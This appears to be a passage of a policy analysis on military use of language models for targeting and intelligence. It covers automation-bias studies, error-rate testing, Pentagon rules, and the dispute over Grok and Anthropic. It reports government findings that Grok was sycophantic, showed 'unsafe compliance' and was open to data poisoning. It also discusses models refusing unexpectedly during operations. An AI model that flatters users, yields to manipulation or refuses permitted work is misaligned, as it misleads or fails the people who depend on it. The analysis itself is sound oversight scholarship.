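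Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

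These rates measure reliance, not error, because some people changed to a correct answer. The participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, on a task where guessing would give about 50%, so many of them had little reason to stick to their own judgement.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice themselves. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. (The study also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.)

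The result is encouraging for future officers, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the finding. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. The task was also much easier to check than a paragraph about a ship's cargo.

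Reviewers can also reject correct advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. They also report an experiment in which cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but it is less informative on this point because the counts seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

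### Doctors with faulty advice from an LLM

The most useful evidence on false advice from an actual LLM comes from medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. CORA, a retrieval system that ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, then showed them an answer with citations. They judged whether the citations supported that answer and could change their own.

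With the advice, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse.

Doctors were misled more often when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. In the 48 cases where the doctor had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought a citation supported CORA. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, so some errors may have been persuasive for other reasons. The doctors' trust was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. An analyst who learns from experience that cited answers are usually right will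 be least suspicious of a false answer when its citation looks relevant.

The same figures imply that CORA alone was right on about 88% of those questions, more than the doctors were with its help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes several randomized trials with a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2025 trial on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Yet doctors with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. A reviewer therefore removes some errors and adds others. In another experiment, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

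Pathologists working with an image-reading AI were much better at avoiding harm from its errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but in only 12 did a pathologist adopt its error and do worse as a result. Some of the other 108 may have been readings the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. Much of the difference may be due to the pathologists' independent access to the evidence. They could examine the tissue themselves, just as the cadets could look at the aircraft, whereas CORA had selected the citations that the dermatologists saw.

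Confident output can also lead people to put less effort into checking. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants worked less when the AI was confident, but overall they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and pass the uncertain ones to people. With an LLM, this would be safe only if its confidence were well calibrated, because nobody would review a confident hallucination.

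### Two thousand targets

The Pentagon's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours averages one every 2.9 minutes, but each review can take longer because teams work in parallel. Fifty teams working around the clock would have 2.4 hours per target. Staff may also have prepared many fixed targets before the war.

Suppose that 1% of the 2,000 targets, or 20, carry a false claim serious enough to change the decision. If reviewers caught 90% of these, they would miss two. If they caught 65%, the share of cases in which doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice, they would miss seven. If they caught 35%, the rate for errors with a convincing citation, they would miss 13. None of these rates comes from real targeting.

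Reviewers could check the files thoroughly if there were enough of them. If each target file contained 20 claims and each claim took three minutes to check, the work would take 2,000 hours. That requires 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 42 people on 12-hour shifts. But commanders often adopt AI to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and only 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Twenty people could not do the checking in this example, even if they had no other work.

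A more accurate model won't necessarily let fewer errors past reviewers, because people check a reliable system less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a model's serious errors fell from 4% of targets to 1%, but the share that reviewers caught fell from 90% to 60%, eight bad targets per 2,000 would remain in both cases.

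Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risk of military AI is people's over-reliance on it, not the technology itself. But halving the model's errors helps exactly as much as halving the share that reviewers miss, so the arithmetic doesn't support that ranking. Cummings is more pessimistic and considers human supervision of weapons run by generative AI unworkable. She argues that operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and then accept recommendations without question. Her argument is most convincing for decisions that take seconds, and less so for a strike on a building, which a commander can usually delay for an hour.

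### What improves checking

The best-supported improvement is to give reviewers the evidence and let them reach their own conclusion. Cummings and Guerlain chose this approach for the Tomahawk, and they cite a supporting study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots without an aid, but pilots with wrong advice did worse. The researchers recommended that displays present information rather than tell the pilot what to do, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. An LLM could likewise find the passages about a ship's cargo and leave the analyst to decide what they mean.

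Reviewers in the aircraft and dermatology experiments gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. A staff officer who starts from a finished AI draft has no earlier answer to defend, so these experiments may understate how often officers would accept the AI's errors.

Labels on AI-written text would help later readers trace a claim, but may not be enough to make them more careful. The cadets changed their answers about equally often whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human. They responded much more to the description of the adviser's testing, even though it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. A useful label would identify the claims that came from a model and link each one to the original document.

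Training probably helps, but a short course might increase reliance on AI before it improves judgement. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge relied on AI more than people with almost none. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, recommends qualification standards for users. It also warns that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

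Kahn and colleagues cite evidence that checklists work best when they make people verify a claim independently. Reviewers can tick a box marked "AI output checked" in a second, but it is harder to skip the check if they have to write down the page of the cargo manifest where they found the item.

A reviewer who checks an independent second source can catch errors that even a careful reader of the first source would miss. If a second reviewer also caught 90% of false claims, and the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, the two remaining bad targets would fall to an average of 0.2. Two people reading the same AI summary would let far more through, so one of them would need to start from different evidence, such as recent imagery instead of the intercepted call.

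Armed forces could also measure how well their reviewers perform. Airport security systems project images of fictional weapons onto screeners' monitors to test whether the screeners notice them. An intelligence office could similarly insert false claims into draft reports, measure what share its reviewers catch, and remove the rest before anyone acts on them.

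## What testing and the law require before use

Measuring how many planted false claims reviewers catch would fit a long tradition in military engineering. Before troops receive a new vehicle or missile, its makers have to estimate how likely each dangerous fault is and how much harm it could do. The current edition of the Pentagon's standard method for this is MIL-STD-882E. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people in defence procurement, notes that programmes must also use this process to assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons.

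### Severity and probability

Engineers list the ways a system could cause harm and rate each one for severity and probability. Severity has four levels, from negligible to catastrophic, with "catastrophic" meaning a death or a loss of at least $10 million. Probability runs from improbable to frequent. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, reproduce example figures from an earlier edition of the standard, in which "frequent" is a chance above 1 in 10 over the life of an item and "improbable" is below 1 in a million. The two ratings together determine what the makers must fix and how senior an official must be to accept the remaining risk.

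Testing a sample to estimate a failure rate works for hydraulic valves. A laboratory can open and close a thousand valves from one production line at the temperature and pressure they will meet in service. Because the next valve off the line will be nearly identical, the share that stuck is a good guide to how often it will stick. A language model has no comparable rate of its own, because how often it fails depends on what people ask. It may name the capital of France correctly every time and get the owner of one obscure ship wrong on nearly every attempt.

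Ordinary software poses a similar problem, and 882E has separate rules for it. According to a passage quoted by LDRA, a seller of software testing tools, engineers cannot estimate software reliability the way they estimate hardware reliability. Instead, they rate how much control the software has, using five categories. "Autonomous" software acts on its own, and "influential" software produces information that people use to make decisions. An LLM that ranks targets for a commander would probably count as influential, or one category higher if the information is critical to safety. The category and the severity of the possible harm determine how thoroughly engineers must examine the software.

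Engineers have to analyse the code itself for the most dangerous software. That would reveal little about an LLM, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that no engineer can read line by line. The engineers would have to rely almost entirely on testing.

A Pentagon handbook quoted in another NDIA presentation has a rule that software with no supporting analysis should be assumed to fail every time. An LLM that drafts target files would then count as always wrong, so reviewers who catch 90% of errors would let one bad file in ten through. To lower that figure, a developer would have to supply evidence about the model or add more independent checks.

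### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a model makes a serious error in a share p of all target files. The chance that it completes n independent files without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the formula 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A test of 300 files without a serious error supports only the claim that the serious-error rate is below 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 files without a serious error. If the model makes one serious error during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need about 47,000 files to support the same claim.

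The table applies this to the example figures from NDIA, with one target file as the unit.

| Probability level | Chance of a serious error | Clean trials needed to rule out anything worse |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Improbable | below 1 in a million | 3 million |

The category an error rate falls into depends on the unit. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per file is "remote" in the table. Over 2,000 targets, the number in Stanley's statement about Grok, the same rate gives an 18% chance of at least one serious error, which is "frequent" if the unit is the whole campaign.

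In SpaceXAI's best published result for a recent Grok, 0.98% of responses contained an unsupported or fabricated claim. That is about a hundred times higher than 1 in 10,000. The two numbers measure different things, since most such claims would never hurt anyone. But reaching 1 in 10,000 would require about 99 of every 100 errors to be harmless or caught by a reviewer.

A test with 30,000 trials is feasible. At ten minutes per answer, experts could grade it in 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years for one person. Software could grade faster, but a grader that is wrong 1% of the time can't confirm an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Many intelligence questions, such as what was in a warehouse, also have no answer key because nobody knows the answer for certain.

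Making the trials independent is harder. Testers often write a few hundred scenarios and have software reword each of them many times. Suppose 30,000 prompts come from 300 scenarios, and the model gets either every version of a scenario right or every version wrong. The test counts as only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 100.

The trials also have to represent real use. Suppose a model makes a serious error on one in 100,000 routine questions and one in 20 obscure ones. If 0.1% of the questions are obscure, its overall error rate is about 0.6 in 10,000, which meets the target. If a war then breaks out somewhere the training text barely covers, and 20% of the questions become obscure, the same model will be wrong about once in every 100 questions. A valve can also be exposed to conditions outside its test range, but engineers can measure temperature and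 pressure, while no gauge measures how obscure a question is to a model.

Each new version of a model needs new testing. Testers can reuse the same 30,000 questions if the developers have not seen them and tuned the model to answer them. A system that uses retrieval changes even when its model stays the same, because the documents it searches change every day.

The formula also assumes that errors happen at random, so it gives no upper limit on how often a model will fail if an enemy keeps sending a forged document known to fool the model.

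### What the Pentagon's own rules cover

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main American policy on weapons that act without an operator. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Developers must follow MIL-STD-882E and test both kinds in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the approval no longer covers the weapon, the officials must review it again, so a major model update could trigger a new review.

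All of this would apply to an LLM that chose targets for an armed drone. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and an LLM that writes a list of targets for a commander doesn't fire anything. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, finds it unclear where the directive places AI that proposes courses of action. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That change would bring the riskiest uses of decision-support systems under the directive's testing rules, but it would not cover an analyst asking a chatbot about a ship's cargo.

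Officials sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But an earlier CSIS analysis, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, noted that the original 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define the phrase. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon declines to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't see how reviewers interpret the phrase.

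President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review of the text every year. No updated version appears to be public. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions" but sets no acceptable error rate.

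The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help keep test results applicable to the model in use. But the memorandum also calls for the newest models "without delay", and testing each one with 30,000 trials would delay its use.

NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. This appears to settle whether the earlier prohibition on automating the deployment of nuclear weapons still stood, which was unclear in January. The 2024 framework had also barred agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers, a rule that addressed almost exactly what went wrong in the Chinese ship case. The privacy group EPIC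 objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

Civilian agencies must follow M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Before an agency uses "high-impact" AI, it must test the system and assess its likely effects, and afterwards it must monitor the system and keep trained people in charge. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Pentagon must follow the memo too, except for AI in national security systems. By law, these include classified systems and systems for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces, but not those for routine administration such as payroll. A tool that decides soldiers' disability claims could need testing under M-25-21,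 while a model that proposes targets on a secret network would not. Under NSPM-11, officials had 90 days to write a separate policy for national security systems and had to keep it consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

Pentagon leaders can also waive much of what remains. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. He named testing and evaluation among the areas where barriers now counted as operational risks. Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882 are not statutes, so the team could presumably waive parts of both. Defense One reported that the accompanying strategy listed "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to remove. eWeek's *‘Not Woke’: Pentagon Embraces Elon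 Musk’s Grok AI Despite Global Backlash* quotes Hegseth's full list of standards for models. The first is that they be "factually accurate", but he gave no number or test for it.

### What Congress has required and proposed

The annual defence authorisation act is a statute, so a waiver team can't set it aside. Recent acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09 and to report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. The act for 2026 also ordered a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. None of these provisions sets a maximum error rate.

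The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more for 2027 in a bill that would write the directive's review process into law, as Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The case of the intercepted Chinese ship would clearly have belonged in those reports if the rule had covered intelligence tools. The Pentagon's operational test office would check performance, but the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

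Parts of the bill would apply to decision-support systems. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it leaves that phrase as vague as the directive does. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version was much shorter and left more to the Pentagon. On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two versions. The Senate's AI rules will bind the Pentagon only if the version that becomes law includes them.

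### The law of war

The law of war applies to an attack whatever the source of the information behind it, including a chatbot. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. The rule of precautions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Both rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts distinction and the duty to take feasible precautions.

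These are the clearest legal limits on decision-support systems, because they bind the people who use the output, whatever the software is called. The meaning of "feasible" depends on the circumstances. A platoon under fire may have to act on a summary, but a headquarters with drone footage of a warehouse and a day to study it can hardly argue that reading an LLM's description was all it could do.

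Neither rule sets an acceptable error rate. Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, so one who relied in good faith on a false report may have broken no law even if civilians died. Test results could change that judgement. A commander who was told that a model invents a fact in one file out of 50, and who skipped an easy check, has a much weaker defence than one who was assured the same file was reliable. If a military never measures the error rate, its commanders lack information they need to decide how much checking the law requires.

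The official told NOTUS that the Pentagon holds an AI tool's operators and their commanders, not the software, responsible for using it lawfully. This position is legally sound, since only people can be court-martialed, but it is a weak safety measure because the operator usually didn't choose the model and has no way to test it.

The protocol also requires states to review new weapons and new "means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid their use. The United States conducts legal reviews of weapons under its own policy, and under Directive 3000.09 the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates them for the autonomous weapons that need senior approval. Whether decision-support systems also need such a review is disputed. One argument for reviewing them is that software which proposes targets influences who dies as much as a missile's guidance does. Others object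 that maps and telephones also help armies find targets, and no lawyer reviews them as weapons. But a staff can check a map once and use it for a year, while an LLM makes new claims in every answer, which is a reason for at least some review of how often those claims are wrong.

### What is known about Grok's tests

No public document gives an error rate for the version of Grok that the Pentagon uses on classified networks. Most of what outsiders know about the government's tests comes from the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (27 February 2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources.

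The reported findings are mainly about security and conduct. In November 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, completed a classified review of several LLMs. The agency found security concerns about Grok that did not apply to other models, including Claude, and this deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The Pentagon's AI office under President Biden had also declined to use it. Officials there found it hard to trace the model's training data and thought xAI had done too little to find weaknesses by attacking its own system.

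The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, approved Grok for all of them in September 2025 (Axios, *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business*, 2025). A GSA team later circulated a report that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok without added protections was too ready to do what users asked. The agency kept Grok off USAi, its platform where federal employees try out models, largely because of safety concerns.

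Two of the findings also bear on accuracy. People who had reviewed Grok in government told the *Journal* that recent tests showed it to be more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, a security flaw that produces factual errors. The GSA also considered Grok too sycophantic, or too inclined to agree with its user, according to Wilkins in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*. An officer who asks a sycophantic model whether a warehouse might hold rockets could get a yes when the answer should be no.

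None of this shows how often Grok hallucinates. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at CSIS, told the *Journal* that Grok and Claude did not perform at the same level across everything the department needed, but that is expert opinion, not a test result. The NSA reviewed a version of Grok that xAI replaced long ago, and the later tests also predate Grok 4.7. Officials had also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which helps in war games. Invented details do less harm there, as long as nobody treats the game's output as real intelligence.

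Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left his post about two weeks before the article appeared. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. His team had sent memos about Grok's safety problems up the chain of command. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, his division wrote the department's policy on generative AI and led its red teaming of advanced models, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The Pentagon lost the head of the office best placed to test Grok in the same month that it allowed Grok onto classified systems. In his public farewell, Johnson praised the team and did not mention Grok.

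The official replies did not address the specific findings. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was excited to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok. Josh Gruenbaum of the GSA said his agency "rigorously" evaluates advanced models, including xAI's, and had followed its established procedures. Musk and xAI did not respond to the *Journal*. Particle.news, which summarizes other outlets' reports, says in *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings* that xAI told the White House it had a separate government platform and was working on safety fixes. If that is true, the government version may be safer than the one the agencies tested, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence for that.

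Senators had asked about testing before the article appeared. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on 10 September 2025. The Office of Senator Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) states that Grok had given wrong names, dates and details when asked about historical events and natural disasters. It acknowledges that all generative AI makes such errors, but argues that Grok stands out because Musk invited X users to help train it and they posted conspiracy theories. The errors it cites all came from the public chatbot. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes Warren's warning that Grok "could harm DoD's strategic decision-making". Her questions included who would be accountable for operational failures caused by Grok.

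In February 2026 another letter to Hegseth, released by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), asked whether the Pentagon had comprehensively compared Grok with other models before announcing its adoption. Warren wrote again on 15 March, after the *Journal*'s report. Most of her second letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), concerns security, including leaks, cyberattacks and the NSA's findings. In the two questions most relevant to hallucination, she asked what safeguards would keep Grok from contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions", and whether the Pentagon had put Grok through any test and evaluation process, as it typically does with other purchases, and if so what the tests were.

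Warren asked for answers by 30 March. No reply to either of her letters appears to be public. The Pentagon could answer much of the question about testing without revealing any targets, by giving the version of Grok it tested, the number and type of trials, and the number of failures.

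## The arguments for a ban and for limited use

Without such figures from the Pentagon, critics and defenders of military LLMs argue mainly from tests of public models and from comparisons with other machines and people. Some critics object to any LLM that influences a weapon, while others object only to Grok. Defenders reply that not using LLMs also has risks, because analysts can't read everything they collect and people make fatal mistakes too.

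### Errors that nobody can predict

Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, wants governments to prohibit the use of generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon. Her argument has three premises:

- Premise 1: Generative AI hallucinates, and no method reliably predicts when it will do so or how large the error will be.
- Premise 2: Armed forces use weapons under extreme uncertainty, where one error can kill.
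- Premise 3: Weapons act too fast for human supervisors to catch the errors.
- Conclusion: Generative AI should stay out of weapons until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations.

The error rates she cites are old. They include 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing, 58% in legal analysis, and 33% to 79% for OpenAI's latest models at the time. In another study she cites, GPT-4 produced a successful plan without significant human help only about 12% of the time. Newer models do much better, so an argument that depended on these numbers would weaken as models improve.

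However, her argument depends mainly on the first premise, and a lower error rate doesn't make the remaining errors easier to predict. Suppose one model gets 1% of target files wrong, but only files that contain handwritten notes. Another gets 0.1% wrong, with no pattern anyone can find. Over 2,000 files, the first model makes 20 errors, but staff can read every file with handwriting themselves. The second makes two errors, which could be in any of the files. A commander could reasonably prefer the first model. Cummings gives a similar example of a self-driving car that detects non-existent objects more often in tunnels because of shadows. Engineers who knew this could fit brighter headlights.

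Unpredictability alone doesn't justify a ban, though. Nobody can predict which artillery shell will fail to explode, but armies use shells because they know roughly how many will fail. An LLM is harder to accept because its error rate changes with the subject, and an enemy can raise it on purpose. Only tests under conditions close to those of war could answer this objection, because even a much better average score doesn't show how often the model will be wrong on a particular subject or under attack.

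Cummings doesn't specify how much better prediction has to become before the ban ends. Researchers can already predict that a model will make more errors about obscure subjects, and comparing two answers removed about two-thirds of Grok 4's wrong answers on SimpleQA. Without a number, a manufacturer could claim next year that the condition has been met, and an opponent could reject that claim however much prediction improves.

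She also raises the best objection to her own proposal, that these systems can't mature without exposure to the real world. Companies didn't learn how often self-driving cars brake for objects that aren't there until the cars had driven on public roads and investigators had collected the crash data. These false detections have caused about twice as many crashes as objects the cars missed. Cummings accepts that simulation alone would probably never make generative AI ready for weapons. But she objects to making the public bear the risk of testing, as happened with self-driving cars, and instead proposes physical test ranges and a national research programme on hallucination. Military drones, by her count, went through 30 years of development before their first deployment in 1995, while generative AI had no military development before it reached the market.

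Armed forces could also have a model assess real targets alongside the normal staff, with nobody acting on its output, and compare the results afterwards. This would test the model on real reports without endangering anyone, but it wouldn't show how officers behave once they rely on the model.

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, makes the same comparison with cars and also finds generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons. Yet it recommends rigorous governance and testing "rather than outright bans", because AI has so many civilian uses. The practical difference may be small, since a test that no current LLM can pass would exclude them all until one can.

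### From weapons to advice

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the debate pays too much attention to human oversight and too little to the accuracy of the models. Her argument extends the case against LLMs from weapons to decision support:

- Premise 1: LLMs fabricate output and are unlikely to cope with situations unlike their training data, which are common in war.
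- Premise 2: The difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon is often one person, who is prone to automation bias.
- Conclusion: A model that is too unreliable to fire a weapon is also too unreliable to recommend targets.

Her claim that these models are often only 50% accurate is too general, because accuracy depends heavily on the task.

Simple arithmetic can test the second premise. If a model makes a serious error in a share e of target files, and reviewers catch a share c of those errors, then a share e(1 − c) of the files still have an uncaught error. Suppose the highest acceptable rate of uncaught errors is 1 in 10,000. An autonomous weapon has no reviewer, so the model has to meet that standard alone. With reviewers who catch 90% of errors, a model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be acceptable. If they catch only 35%, as the doctors did when a citation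 seemed to support the wrong answer, the model's error rate can't exceed about 1 in 6,500, which is not much easier to meet than the standard for a weapon.

Khlaaf's conclusion therefore doesn't follow for every model, because a good reviewer can make a mediocre model acceptable. But it may well hold for current models. If a model makes a serious error 1 time in 100, reviewers would have to catch 99% of those errors, and none of the experiments on human checking comes close to showing that they can.

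### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

Anthropic objects only to the last step, in which a machine selects and attacks targets with no person involved. Amodei (2026) gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic will not knowingly supply a product that endangers American troops and civilians. He therefore concluded that Claude must not be used in such weapons for now.

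The refusal is narrower than either of the bans above. Amodei calls partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses. He adds that even fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical, and that the Pentagon did not accept an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. (Anthropic also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but on grounds of civil liberties, not accuracy.)

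Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied publicly that the Pentagon had no interest in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", but he insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later explained why the two sides still couldn't agree. In a podcast quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said he had asked Anthropic about a Chinese hypersonic missile that left only 90 seconds to respond, and about a drone swarm, and that the company offered an exception each time. Michael found this unworkable because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. Google, OpenAI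 and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Michael's examples are good arguments for autonomy, since no person can assess a whole swarm in a few seconds. They are weaker arguments for giving the decision to an LLM, because software that applies rules to radar data can already shoot down incoming missiles without one. Michael considers the missile defence low-risk because it would operate in space against an object that is already attacking. His examples leave out the hardest cases, such as a building that may be either a barracks or a clinic, where there is usually time to look again.

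According to Breaking Defense (2026), he has also argued that existing law and the department's own rules are enough of a safeguard. That argument is less convincing because the rules on autonomous weapons don't clearly cover software that only recommends targets, and because the Pentagon has given a team the power to waive requirements.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's policies, defends the Pentagon on different grounds. He argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). This is a serious point about who should decide in a democracy, and Amodei agrees that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the government's right to use a model has no bearing on whether the model is accurate enough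 to trust.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to C4ISRNet's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important operations to fail. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported in September that Michael had confirmed the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI workload away from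 Anthropic.

Katsas's concern is valid, because a model that stops answering during an attack has also failed. A military buyer should measure wrongful refusals as well as false statements. Refusing a forbidden request is different from admitting ignorance, but training a model to refuse less may also teach it to guess more when it doesn't know the answer, so developers should check for this.

Even Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's Project Maven, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and described LLMs as "not ready for prime time in national security settings", particularly in fully autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026). Khlaaf, however, calls the company's position "safety theater" because the same unreliable models remain available for choosing targets.

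### The case against Grok in particular

Other critics want the government to stop using one model, Grok. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and 29 other organisations sent the letter *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) to the White House budget office on 2 February. They argue that federal rules require the AI the government buys to be truth-seeking and accurate, and require agencies to stop using a system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. They also say that Grok has repeatedly produced false, antisemitic and sexually abusive material. They conclude that the government must suspend Grok while investigating it, and should disclose all its safety tests and risk assessments of the model.

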